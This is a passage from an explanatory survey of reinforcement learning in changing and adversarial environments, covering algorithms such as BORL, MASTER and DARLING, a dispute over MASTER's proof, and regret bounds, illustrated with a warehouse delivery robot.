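| General function class (Feng and colleagues) | Efficient while $\Delta$ is small | Class contains the optimal values and is closed under planning, in every episode | Variation within the window |

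### What if the budget is wrong?

All these agents need to be told in advance how much the environment will change. An engineer could estimate this from maintenance logs or past seasons, but the estimate may be wrong, and the trade-off for restarts shows that overestimating change is much safer than underestimating it. In the earlier example of a million rounds, with constants set to one, if the engineer expects $\Delta=1{,}000$ and the truth is 10, the agent restarts every 63 rounds and loses about 13% of the available reward instead of 4%. If the engineer expects 10 and the truth is 1,000, the agent restarts every 1,360 rounds. The term for stale data alone then exceeds the total available reward, so the guarantee is empty. The right interval would have limited the loss to about 19%.

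An agent can also choose its memory length without any estimate of $\Delta$. Cheung and colleagues calculate that their bound on the loss then grows in proportion to $\Delta+1$ instead of the fourth root of $\Delta+1$. The bound becomes uninformative once $\Delta$ reaches the order of $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 when $T$ is a million steps. Their second algorithm, BORL, avoids this faster growth by trying different memory lengths during the run.

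## Can an agent track change without knowing how much is coming?

An agent whose memory length is tuned to the variation budget Δ can lose its guarantee if the engineer underestimates Δ. A prior-free algorithm doesn't need this estimate. It can try several memory lengths during the run, or test for changes and restart when it finds one.

### Trying out memory lengths

BORL, by Cheung and colleagues, divides the run into blocks of equal length and keeps a short list of candidate memory lengths. In each block, a bandit algorithm picks one candidate, a fresh sliding-window learner runs with that memory length, and BORL records the total reward. Over time, the bandit algorithm favours the candidates that yield the most reward.

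A longer block length $M$ reduces the loss from relearning but increases the loss from choosing among the candidates. No memory can be longer than a block, so the agent loses about $T/\sqrt{M}$ to relearning, as with periodic restarts. There are $T/M$ blocks, and the reward from each can be anything from 0 to $M$, so the agent loses about $M\sqrt{T/M}=\sqrt{TM}$ before it settles on a good candidate. The two losses are equal at $M=\sqrt{T}$, where each is about $T^{3/4}$.

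*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) therefore lists BORL's rate as $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}+T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, with constants set to one, each block lasts 1,000 rounds and each of the two losses is about 3% of the available reward, even if nothing ever changes. An agent that knew its environment was stationary would lose about 0.1%.

### How MASTER works

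Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, tests for changes in the environment. It wraps a base algorithm that the designer chooses, and the base algorithm only has to work well while the environment stays nearly constant. A round is one episode, which for the robot is one delivery.

In every round $t$, the base algorithm must output an optimistic estimate $\tilde f_t$ of the reward that the best policy would earn. Write $f^*_t$ for the true value of that reward, $R_t$ for the reward the agent collects, and $\Delta_{[1,t]}$ for the change since the base algorithm started. With high probability, the estimates must satisfy

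$$\tilde f_t\ \ge\ \min_{\tau\le t} f^*_\tau-\Delta_{[1,t]}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}(\tilde f_\tau-R_\tau)\ \le\ \rho(t)+\Delta_{[1,t]}.$$

In an unchanging environment, this means the estimates are never too low and on average exceed the collected rewards by at most $\rho(t)$, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$. The conditions need to hold only while $\Delta_{[1,t]}$ is at most $\rho(t)$. This is how MASTER avoids the exponent 3/4 that restarts and discounting get in linear MDPs, where the proofs have to cover larger changes within the memory. According to Wei and Luo, every algorithm they know of that uses upper confidence bounds meets the requirement.

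A single copy of the base algorithm can detect when conditions get worse. If the robot is driving fast and the floor gets wet, its reward per delivery falls from 1.0 to 0.2, far below its estimates. But the algorithm can miss an improvement. If the floor dries after the robot has almost stopped driving fast, it keeps earning the expected 0.6 per delivery by driving slowly. A fresh copy has no record of the wet floor, so it tries both speeds.

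MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the base algorithm at random times. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, with one copy covering the whole block. For every shorter length in this sequence, MASTER divides the block into slots of that length and independently runs a copy in each slot with probability $\rho(\text{block length})/\rho(\text{slot length})$. The following schedule is for a block of 1,024 deliveries, with $\rho(t)$ proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. Lengths not shown, such as 512, follow the same pattern.

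| Length of copy | Slots in the block | Chance per slot | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 4 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 |

When several copies cover the same round, the shortest one acts and learns while the others pause with their memories intact. Short copies detect large changes early, but they can't detect small ones because an average over a few rounds is noisy. Giving short copies priority prevents a long copy from delaying that early detection.

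After every round, MASTER applies two tests. Both use an inflated version of $\rho$,

$$\hat\rho(t)=6\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(t),$$

where $\delta$ sets the probability with which the guarantee may fail. The improvement test applies when a copy of length $\ell$ finishes. It compares the average reward during that copy's slot with the lowest optimistic estimate in the block so far, and it fires if the reward is higher by at least $9\hat\rho(\ell)$. The shortfall test looks at all $k$ rounds since the start of the block and fires if the estimates exceed the rewards by an average of at least $3\hat\rho(k)$. If either test fires, the agent discards everything it has learned and starts again with a block of one round. If neither does, the next block is twice as long.

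The claimed regret is of order $\min\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\}$ for an agent that knows neither $L$ nor $\Delta$. $L$ is the number of stretches without change, which is one more than the number of changes. When changes are rare and abrupt, $\sqrt{LT}$ improves on the $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ of periodic restarts, sliding windows and discounting.

For one continuous run without resets, Wei and Luo modify the widened confidence set of Cheung and colleagues. Their agent starts with a small amount of widening and doubles it when the estimated diameter gets too large. If the total amount of widening passes a limit, the agent treats this as a sign of change and restarts. The claimed bound is of order

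$$\min\{D S\sqrt{ALT},\ D S^{2/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+DS\sqrt{AT}\},$$

which would remove the gap between $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound's $T^{2/3}$. But the agent has to know the largest diameter $D$ that will occur. If the engineer knows neither $D$ nor the amount of change, MASTER has to try out guesses for $D$ with BORL's method, and the additional cost of order $T^{3/4}$ returns.

### How long before the tests can fire?

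The rates leave out constants and logarithms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put them back. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average reward of a copy can exceed an estimate by at most 1. The improvement test can therefore fire only if its threshold $54(\log_2T+1)\ln(T/\delta)\rho(\ell)$ is at most 1. MASTER's assumptions require $\rho(\ell)$ to be at least $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, and no copy is longer than the run, so this means

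$$\sqrt T\ \ge\ 54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\ln(T/\delta).$$

Even with $\delta$ close to 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, $T$ has to be at least 1.24 billion. At one delivery a minute, that is about 2,400 years. Gerogiannis and colleagues give the 1.24 billion figure as the minimum for the whole detection mechanism. The shortfall test has a factor of 18 instead of 54, so by the same inequality it could fire on its own from about 80 million rounds, or 150 years.

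These figures are best cases. With the function $\rho$ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, a problem with only two actions needs at least 143 billion rounds. If the quantities in the tests never exceed 0.1, the minimum is about 313 billion rounds, even with the smallest permitted $\rho$.

The conservative thresholds also inflate the regret bound. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the bound in MASTER's proof is at least

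$$24\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln T\,\sqrt T\,(1+15\ln T).$$

For $T=1{,}000{,}000$, the factors are 24, 20.9, 13.8, 1,000 and 208, and their product is about 1.45 billion. This is about 1,445 times the largest possible loss, which is one million. The guarantee stays above the largest possible loss until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$ rounds.

| Rounds | Time at one delivery a minute | Lowest threshold of the improvement test | Bound divided by largest possible loss |
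|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1.9 years | 15.6 | 1,445 |
| $10^9$ | 1,900 years | 1.09 | 152 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.9 million years | 0.06 | 11 |
| $10^{15}$ | 1.9 billion years | 0.003 | 0.7 |

None of this contradicts the claimed rate, which describes how the loss grows in very long runs. The calculation applies only to these thresholds, and a sharper analysis might justify lower ones. A designer can lower the thresholds without such an analysis, but then the theorem no longer covers the algorithm.

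When its tests cannot fire, MASTER only runs its random schedule of fresh copies. Gerogiannis and colleagues checked this on five-action bandits in runs of up to 100,000 rounds, and averaged the results across 4,000 trials. Changes came either at even intervals or at random times. In one set of problems, each change moved some of the average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder set, the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. To make the comparison fair, they fixed MASTER's block length at the length of the run.

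MASTER declared no changes in any setting. Its regret closely resembled that of a standard bandit algorithm that restarts with 5% probability each round. Algorithms with a conventional statistical change detector lost less reward. With ten evenly spaced changes of the larger kind, two of these algorithms declared 8.3 and 9.0 changes on average. On the harder problems, the first of these found only about 1.2 of the ten.

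The theorem rules out detection by MASTER in runs this short, so it was certain to record zero detections. The comparison with conventional detectors is more informative because it shows that the changes were large enough to detect from the data.

### The dispute over MASTER's proof

A more serious objection is that the proof of MASTER's rate is wrong. The proof splits the loss into two parts. The first is how far the optimistic estimates exceed the rewards, which the shortfall test limits directly. The second is how far the estimates fall below what the best policy could now earn, as they do after the floor dries. The agent cannot observe this second part, so the proof relies on a waiting time in Lemma 17.

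Once the estimates are too low by a certain amount, the next copy of the right length will earn enough to trigger the improvement test, so the loss can continue only until such a copy starts. If each slot independently starts a copy with probability $p$, the average wait is about $1/p$ slots. In the block of 1,024 deliveries, each 16-delivery slot has a 1 in 8 chance of starting a copy of length 16, so the average wait is about eight slots, or 128 deliveries.

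Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, object that the lemma counts only slots that come up while the block is still running. Whether it is still running depends on the test results, which depend on which copies the coin tosses have scheduled. So, they argue, given that the block is still running, the chance of a new copy is no longer $p$ and the tosses are no longer independent. They add that dropping this condition does not help, since rounds after a restart belong to a new block with different slots. In the main text they write that, to their knowledge, the error cannot be fixed. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they doubt that there is an easy fix and believe that the error could invalidate the bound unless someone finds a completely different proof.

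The objection may have an answer. Whether the block is still running when a slot comes up depends only on earlier rounds, and the coin for that slot affects only what happens from then on. So knowing that the block has lasted this long doesn't change the odds for that coin. Similarly, a gambler who plans to leave after his first win has the same odds on every toss he makes. The lemma also uses one quantity from the current round, the estimate of the copy that acts in it, so a repair might have to start counting one slot later. This is only a sketch, and a full check would have to go through the rest of MASTER's long analysis.

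MASTER's rate is a published theorem, but its proof is currently disputed. A reply from Wei and Luo, a correction or an independent check would help settle the dispute, but none is easy to find. An independent check would be especially useful because both critical papers come from the same three researchers, who also propose a competing algorithm.

Other results build on MASTER. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can approximate MASTER, and bounds the difference in regret between the two. Any gap in MASTER's guarantee may therefore also affect the transformer's.

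Even if the lemma fails, some prior-free results remain. Wei and Luo credit two groups with near-optimal prior-free bandit algorithms in 2019, based on different methods. For MDPs, BORL and a prior-free version of restarted Q-learning by Mao and colleagues are still available. The latter also adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to the regret.

### DARLING and random probing

The competing algorithm, DARLING, applies to episodic MDPs that are piecewise stationary, with $N_T$ abrupt changes over $T$ episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues first prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}$ in such environments.

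The hard example extends the block argument for bandits. In each episode, the agent decides when to leave a waiting state, moves down a branching tree, and picks an action at the end of a branch. It then lands in a good or a bad final state, usually with equal probability. A few combinations of branch, action and time lead to the good state slightly more often. After each change, the best combination can be one that the agent has hardly tried, so the agent has to search through on the order of $SAH$ combinations in every stretch between changes. The changes come at even intervals, so an agent that knew their dates would face the same bound, which therefore reflects the difficulty of relearning and not the extra difficulty of locating the changes.

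MASTER's claimed bound for these problems, $\sqrt{SAH^5N_TT}$, is larger by a factor of $H$, which is 600 for the robot. DARLING's bound matches the lower bound apart from logarithms, under two further assumptions. With constants and logarithms set to one, DARLING's bound would become informative for the robot and its single leak after 180,000 one-minute trips, or 125 days, compared with 220,000 years for restarted Q-learning.

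Like MASTER, DARLING wraps a base algorithm and restarts it after an alarm, but it tests the environment directly instead of checking whether the base algorithm meets its regret guarantee. For every state, action and step of the episode, it records the rewards and the next states. A standard detector then looks for a shift in the average of each record. A good learner rarely takes actions that look inferior, so many records would stay nearly empty if DARLING relied on the learner's ordinary data. It therefore inserts probing episodes at regular intervals, in which it chooses every action at random and uses the data only for detection.

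For the robot, probing means accelerating, coasting or braking at random for a whole trip, possibly with a heavy load and people nearby. The theorem sets the share of probing episodes, up to the first restart, at

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAH}}{2\sqrt T\,(\ln T)^2}.$$

With 100 states, 3 actions, 600 steps and a million trips, this is about one trip in 900, or 1,100 random trips in total. The share rises after each restart. Random trips reduce the reward, and they are also a safety problem in themselves.

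The theorem's reachability assumption is that an agent acting at random has at least some fixed probability $p_m$ of being in any given state at any given step. As written, this fails for a robot that starts from rest, since it cannot be at full speed in its first step. The assumption presumably covers only the states that can occur at each step, but even then $p_m$ can be tiny. If reaching a state takes ten specific actions in a row, an agent that picks among three actions at random gets there in one try out of 59,049. If only one trip in 900 is random, the agent reaches that state about once in 53 million trips, or once a century.

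A condition like this seems unavoidable, as Gerogiannis and colleagues point out, because an agent cannot detect a change in a place it never visits. The theorem therefore guarantees little in rare and dangerous situations, where an undetected change may do the most harm.

The separability assumption requires changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data before each one and raise an alarm after it. The robot has 180,000 combinations of state, action and step. Even if random driving spread it evenly over its states, the 1,100 random trips would produce only about four observations of each combination. The detector from the experiments needs at least 28 to raise an alarm at the false-alarm rate that the theorem requires. A million trips are therefore too few to satisfy the assumption, and the figure of 125 days cannot be reached.

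In linear MDPs, which can have infinitely many states, DARLING monitors only as many state-action pairs as there are features. It requires each of these pairs to occur with probability at least $1/(2d)$ under random actions, where $d$ is the number of features. The agent does not know in advance which pairs to monitor, so it acts purely at random for a number of episodes at the start and after every restart. With ten features, three actions and a million trips of 600 steps each, the theorem's formula gives about 30,000 random trips each time, or three weeks of uninterrupted driving.

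Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten small benchmark problems, five tabular and five linear, over 50,000 episodes. The settings with the most frequent changes averaged 659 changes, and other settings had gradual drift. DARLING collected more reward than all its competitors, including some that received prior information about the changes, and took about one or two milliseconds per episode. MASTER was among the competitors, although Gerogiannis and colleagues calculated that its tests would need at least $10^{19}$ episodes to fire on tabular problems.

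These experiments broke the theorem's assumptions in almost all cases, and they allowed more false alarms than the theorem does. The experiments on linear problems also used a simpler choice of what to monitor in place of the random calibration period. The results are therefore good evidence that direct detection works on small problems with frequent changes, but they do not test the theorem. As far as is known, no independent team has repeated the experiments yet.

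### The price of not knowing

Zhang works out how much worse off an agent is when it has to find the changes itself, for bandits with noiseless rewards in which one action may improve at an unknown time. The robot faces such a problem when it drives slowly after a leak and the floor may or may not dry. It loses 0.4 in reward each time it delivers fast on a wet floor or slowly on a dry one. A single fast delivery reveals whether the floor has dried.

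Suppose the robot is willing to lose a total of $r$ on checks if the floor never dries. At a cost of $g=0.4$ each, it can afford $r/g$ checks. Spread over $T$ deliveries, they are $gT/r$ deliveries apart, so after the floor dries the robot may lose about $g^2T/r$ before it notices. Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. With $n$ actions that might improve, the smallest achievable worst-case loss if a change happens is of order

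$$\min\Big\{gT,\ g\sqrt{nT}+\frac{g^2nT}{r+gn}\Big\}.$$

Over a million deliveries, with constants set to one, a robot that risks 10 on checks can lose about 15,800 if the floor dries. A robot that risks 400 can lose about 800, and one that never checks can lose 400,000.

An agent that knows the variation budget can do much better in the easy cases. With $A$ actions and noiseless rewards, it loses about $A$ if it knows that nothing will change, and about $\sqrt{AT}$ if it knows that the budget is around 1. With two actions and a million rounds, these losses are about 2 and 1,414. If an agent that does not know which case it is in accepts a loss of about 53 from checking for changes, it could still lose about 37,600 if a change comes. Both losses are about 27 times those of the informed agent. Zhang shows that, in general, the worst-case factor is at least of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

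The penalty is this large only because the rewards have no noise. With noisy rewards, finding the best action incurs a worst-case loss of order $\sqrt{AT}$ even in an unchanging bandit. Checks that add a similar loss do not change the order of growth, so bandit algorithms that don't know how much change is coming can match the rates of those that do.

Zhang's proof covers only bandits, but bandits are a special case of MDPs, so any algorithm that must work for every MDP faces the same trade-off. In an MDP with several states, the agent must also reach the state that may have changed, and the formula does not account for this.

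## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the changes?

The bounds for changing environments depend on how much or how often the environment changes. An adversary need not respect any such limit, and without one no algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret, even in problems without states. Theorists who study adversaries therefore usually aim for low static regret, which is measured against the best fixed policy. This goal is modest, since even the robot that never slows down after the leak meets it. Agents can reach it when the adversary changes only the rewards, but doing so can take an extremely long run when the adversary also controls the dynamics.

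### Adversaries that plan ahead and adversaries that react

An oblivious adversary fixes all its changes before the run begins. It may know the agent's algorithm, as in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023), but it cannot respond to what the agent does. An adaptive adversary chooses its changes in response to the agent's behaviour. In *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019), for example, the adversary knows the agent's past actions and current state when it sets the reward, but not the action the agent is about to take. Someone who floods the aisles on a fixed timetable is an oblivious adversary, while someone who waits to flood them until the robot is fast and heavily loaded is an adaptive one.

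Static regret can mislead when the adversary reacts to the agent. Suppose a saboteur wets the floor whenever the robot drove fast on its previous trip, and otherwise leaves it dry. A robot that always drives slowly has a dry floor and earns 0.6 per trip. Driving fast on the same dry floor would earn 1.0, so the slow robot's static regret is 0.4 per trip. But a robot that always drove fast would face a wet floor from its second trip on and earn only 0.2 per trip. Policy regret accounts for how the adversary would respond to the alternative policy, and by this measure the slow robot has lost nothing.

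*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that achieving low policy regret is statistically hard in general. It also gives algorithms with policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the adversary has a limited memory and its responses follow a certain regular pattern. Some steps of these algorithms are computationally inefficient. For adversaries that remember more than one round, the bound also depends on the smallest positive probability of visiting a state, and it is an open question whether this dependence is necessary.

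Most of the theorems below concern oblivious adversaries. If an oblivious adversary can defeat every algorithm, an adaptive one can too, because it can ignore what it sees. But a guarantee against oblivious adversaries may not hold against adaptive ones.

### Why changing rewards are manageable

In 2009, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour studied an agent that knows the environment's fixed dynamics while an adversary changes the rewards. Their algorithm has static regret of order $\sqrt T$ under a mixing condition, which requires the agent's starting state to matter less over time.

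The idea is easiest to see in episodes. Write $q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected number of times per episode that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\ell_t(s,a)$ is the loss that the adversary attaches to this action in episode $t$, the policy's expected loss is

$$\ell_t(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}q^\pi(s,a)\,\ell_t(s,a).$$

When the dynamics are fixed, $q^\pi$ stays the same in every episode. Suppose a policy brakes within a metre of a pallet twice per trip on average. If the adversary raises the loss for each such braking event from 0.1 to 0.5, the policy's expected loss rises by 0.8. An agent that knows the new losses can calculate this without trying the policy, so it can calculate every policy's expected loss after every episode.

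A standard algorithm gives each of $N$ policies a weight, multiplies it by $(1-\eta)^{\text{loss}}$ after each round, and picks each policy with probability proportional to its weight. If losses are between 0 and 1, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most about $(\log N)/\eta+\eta T$. A small $\eta$ makes the agent slow to favour good policies, while a large one makes it overreact to recent losses. The best choice of $\eta$ gives a bound of about $2\sqrt{T\log N}$. A robot with 100 states and three actions has $3^{100}$ deterministic policies, but the logarithm of $3^{100}$ is only about 110, so over a million rounds the regret is at most about 2% of the largest possible loss.

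In one continuous run, changing policy has a further cost, because the agent starts the new policy from a state that the old one led to. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, keep this cost small with an algorithm that rarely switches. They require any difference between two probability distributions over states to shrink by a factor of at least $e^{-1/\tau}$ per step, whatever the policy. The expected regret against any policy in a set $\Pi$ is then at most

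$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|}+\log|\Pi|.$$

This theorem covers an oblivious adversary that reveals its choices after each step. The adversary can even change the dynamics, provided all the dynamics it uses satisfy the mixing condition.

With $3^{100}$ policies and $\tau=10$, which means differences shrink by about 10% per step, the bound drops below $T$ after 4.6 million steps, or five days at ten decisions a second. With $\tau=100$, that takes about 140 years. The robot does not satisfy the condition for any $\tau$, because a robot at full speed and one at a standstill ten metres away have no possible next state in common. The algorithm would also have to store $3^{100}$ weights, which no computer can do.

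The agent needs less information if the dynamics stay fixed. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues cite a 2020 bound of order $L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$ for $T$ episodes of $L$ steps. It applies when the agent doesn't know the dynamics and sees only the losses of the actions it took. $|S|$ counts each state separately at each step, so the robot has 60,000 states. With constants and logarithms set to one, the bound becomes informative after about 20,000 years of one-minute trips. The bound also covers only rewards. If an adversary sets safety costs too, an impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues applies, even when the problem has no states.

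### Why changing dynamics are hard to compute with

If the adversary changes the dynamics, $q^\pi$ changes from one episode to the next. An agent that learns the new dynamics after each episode can still score each policy, but it can no longer search one fixed set of values of $q$ for the best one. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that this is a serious computational difficulty by relating it to the problem of learning parity with noise.

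In each round of the puzzle, the learner sees a string of $n$ bits and predicts a label of 0 or 1. The label shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is even or odd, but some labels are wrong. The fastest known algorithm takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that nobody will find a much faster one.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues turn the puzzle into a route-finding problem. The bits determine a graph with two nodes in each layer. The agent chooses a path through the graph, and its current node shows whether it has counted an even or odd number of ones so far. The agent incurs the loss for a wrong label on the last edge. A polynomial-time algorithm with sublinear regret on all such graphs would therefore solve the puzzle in polynomial time.

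The adversary in this result is oblivious and reveals the graph and all the losses in every round, so the agent is limited by computing time rather than by missing information. The result depends on the puzzle being hard, which nobody has proved. It replaced a hardness claim by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour that has been retracted. According to an earlier version by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), the proof of that claim seemed to assume that the agent chooses a deterministic policy before seeing its state.

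The difficulty arises only when the adversary controls both the graphs and the losses. Efficient algorithms exist when either is random. Another efficient algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to the number of different graphs, so an adversary that can only alternate between a few graphs is much less of a problem.

### A combination lock with 20 steps

In practice, an agent sees only what happens to it. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* that even unlimited computing power does not help an agent with such limited feedback.

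The proof uses a kind of combination lock. At each step, the agent is in a left or a right state, one on the winning path and the other on the losing path, and presses one of two buttons. A secret code, the same in every episode, determines which button keeps the agent on the winning path. One wrong press puts it on the losing path until the episode ends. In every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each step to decide which side is the winning one, so the agent sees a random sequence of lefts and rights whether it is winning or losing. It can learn about the code only from the noisy reward at the end.

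The adversary can toss all its coins before the run, so it is oblivious. The best policy also stays the same throughout, because the correct button depends only on the code and on the side the agent sees. Even so, every algorithm has worst-case static regret of at least order

$$\min\{\sqrt{2^H K},\,K\}$$

over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps.

For $H=20$, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ codes. In runs that are not too long, the proof sets the average reward at 0.5 for the correct code and 0.25 for all others. Telling these apart takes about $1/0.25^2=16$ attempts per code, so trying all the codes takes about 17 million episodes, or 32 years if each episode is a one-minute trip. Until then, the agent does little better than guessing. In longer runs, the code can stay hidden if the difference in reward is smaller. With constants set to one, the average loss is still about 0.1 per episode after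 100 million episodes and 0.01 after 10 billion.

Each additional step doubles the number of codes, and an episode with 600 steps has about $4\times10^{180}$. The robot may adapt quickly to a wet warehouse, which is nothing like a combination lock. But no theorem can guarantee low static regret for all adversarial dynamics without further assumptions or exponentially long runs. The mixing condition is one such assumption, and it excludes the lock because a wrong press affects the rest of the episode.

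### Opponents in a game

In a Markov game, the next state and the rewards depend on the actions of several players, so when an opponent changes its policy, the dynamics change from the agent's perspective. Tian and colleagues turn their lock into a two-player game by giving the opponent four actions, enough to produce every transition. The lower bound then holds for an agent that cannot see the opponent's actions.

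Even an agent that sees its opponent's actions cannot always keep its regret low. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that the static regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps can be of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ even when the opponent never changes its policy, if that policy can react to everything that has happened in the episode. Such an opponent can use its memory to imitate an environment with a hidden state. If the opponent instead draws one of $H$ memoryless policies at random for each episode, the lower bound is $\min\{K,2^H\}/H$. With 20-step episodes, both bounds grow in proportion to $K$ for about the first million episodes.

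The agent can do much better if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. Its regret against the best memoryless policy is then of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$, where $A$ is the number of action pairs, even if the opponent uses memory and changes its policy every episode. However, Liu, Wang and Jin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret that is polynomial in the size of the game, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve all problems in the class NP, which computer scientists consider very unlikely. This holds even if the agent knows the game and the opponent chooses from a small known set of policies.

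If the benchmark also includes policies with memory, revealing the policy still helps as long as the opponent uses few different policies. Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm whose regret in that case is again of order $\sqrt K$. But they also prove a lower bound of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ for an opponent that has $2^H$ policies to choose from. Suppose such an opponent makes 20 random binary moves per episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 by matching the last one. Because the moves are random, there is nothing to learn, and every agent earns 0.5 per episode on average. Over 1,000 episodes, though, the first 19 moves identify almost every episode uniquely, so a policy with memory, chosen in hindsight, can match nearly every last move. The agent's regret is therefore close to 500.

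### Settling for the minimax value

Tian and colleagues therefore use a weaker benchmark, the minimax value, which is the most the agent can secure against the best possible opponent. In long runs, their algorithm falls short of it by at most order $H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, where $A$ counts only the agent's own actions. The algorithm does not need to see the opponent's actions. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this bound to order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ for a somewhat stronger benchmark, against an opponent that may follow any policy in each episode. For 20 steps, 100 states and three actions, with constants and logarithms set to one, the new bound becomes informative after about 600,000 episodes.

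The minimax value can be much lower than what a good learner would earn. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of $K$ games and paper in the second. Always playing paper wins $K/2$ games and draws the rest, while the minimax value is zero. If someone can wet the floor at any time, the robot's minimax value is 0.6 per delivery, which it earns by always driving slowly. In the example with 700 dry and 300 wet deliveries, the slow robot earns 600, which equals this benchmark, while the robot that slows down late earns 860. So an agent can satisfy this guarantee by being robust, without ever adapting. Robust planning aims for the same kind of guarantee by preparing for the worst model in a fixed set.

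### When the adversary can do only limited damage

Some adversaries tamper with the environment only occasionally, a case between fixed and arbitrary dynamics. Theorists measure the tampering by the corruption, which is the distance between the actual dynamics and those of a fixed reference MDP, summed over all episodes.

*Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Lykouris and colleagues, 2019) gave the first such bounds for agents whose rewards and dynamics can both be tampered with. According to Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 bound is of order $C\sqrt T+C^2$ in the worst case, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $C$ is the number of corrupted ones. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a bound of order $\sqrt T+C$. For a million episodes, of which 100 are corrupted, $C\sqrt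 T+C^2$ is 110,000 and $\sqrt T+C$ is 1,100.

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues let an oblivious adversary choose the rewards freely, and their measure of corruption, $C^{\mathsf P}$, counts only changes to the dynamics. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, their static regret is of order $\sqrt T+C^{\mathsf P}$. The agent widens its confidence set to allow for corruption. If it has tried an action $m$ times in some state, corruption can shift the observed frequency of any outcome by at most about $C^{\mathsf P}/m$. With $C^{\mathsf P}=100$ and $m=10{,}000$, this is 0.01, which the algorithm multiplies by 64 to be safe. An agent that does not know $C^{\mathsf P}$ can try several guesses, much as BORL does with memory lengths, but this increases the regret bound by logarithmic factors.

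If the adversary adds the same amount of corruption in every episode, $C^{\mathsf P}$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound. The average loss then need not shrink, however long the agent learns. In the full theorem, the corruption term is

$$C^{\mathsf P}\,L\,|S|^4\,|A|,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The largest possible loss is $LT$, so the theorem promises something only if the corruption per episode is below $1/(|S|^4|A|)$. For a toy problem with 20 states and two actions, this is one part in 320,000.

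A better algorithm could lower this factor but not remove the problem. An adversary can use the combination lock in one episode out of ten and make all policies equally good in the other nine. The agent can then learn about the code from only a tenth of the episodes, and until it finds the code, it loses a constant amount per episode on average.

Corruption also counts a permanent change again in every later episode. The leak uses up a variation budget of 1,080 once, but with 700 dry trips followed by 300 wet ones, it adds 1,080 to $C^{\mathsf P}$ on every wet trip, for a total of 324,000. Corruption bounds are therefore better suited to brief tampering, where the old conditions return afterward. An agent that restarts or forgets old data has a more useful guarantee when the change is lasting.

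The table shows which adversary each result covers.

| Result | Adversary | What it controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, mixing | Oblivious | Rewards, and dynamics that mix | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, route-finding | Oblivious | Rewards and dynamics | No efficient algorithm if noisy parity is hard |
| Tian and colleagues, lock | Oblivious | Rewards and dynamics | Regret of at least order $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ |
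| Liu, Wang and Jin, visible actions | Fixed policy that reacts within each episode | Opponent's moves | Regret of at least order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ |
| Liu, Luo and colleagues | Any policy in each episode | Opponent's moves | Order $\sqrt K$ against a weaker benchmark |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Adaptive, with limited memory and regular responses | Opponent's moves | Policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ |
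| Jin and colleagues | Oblivious | Rewards, and dynamics within a corruption budget | Regret of order $\sqrt T+C^{\mathsf P}$ |

### Superhuman Go programs

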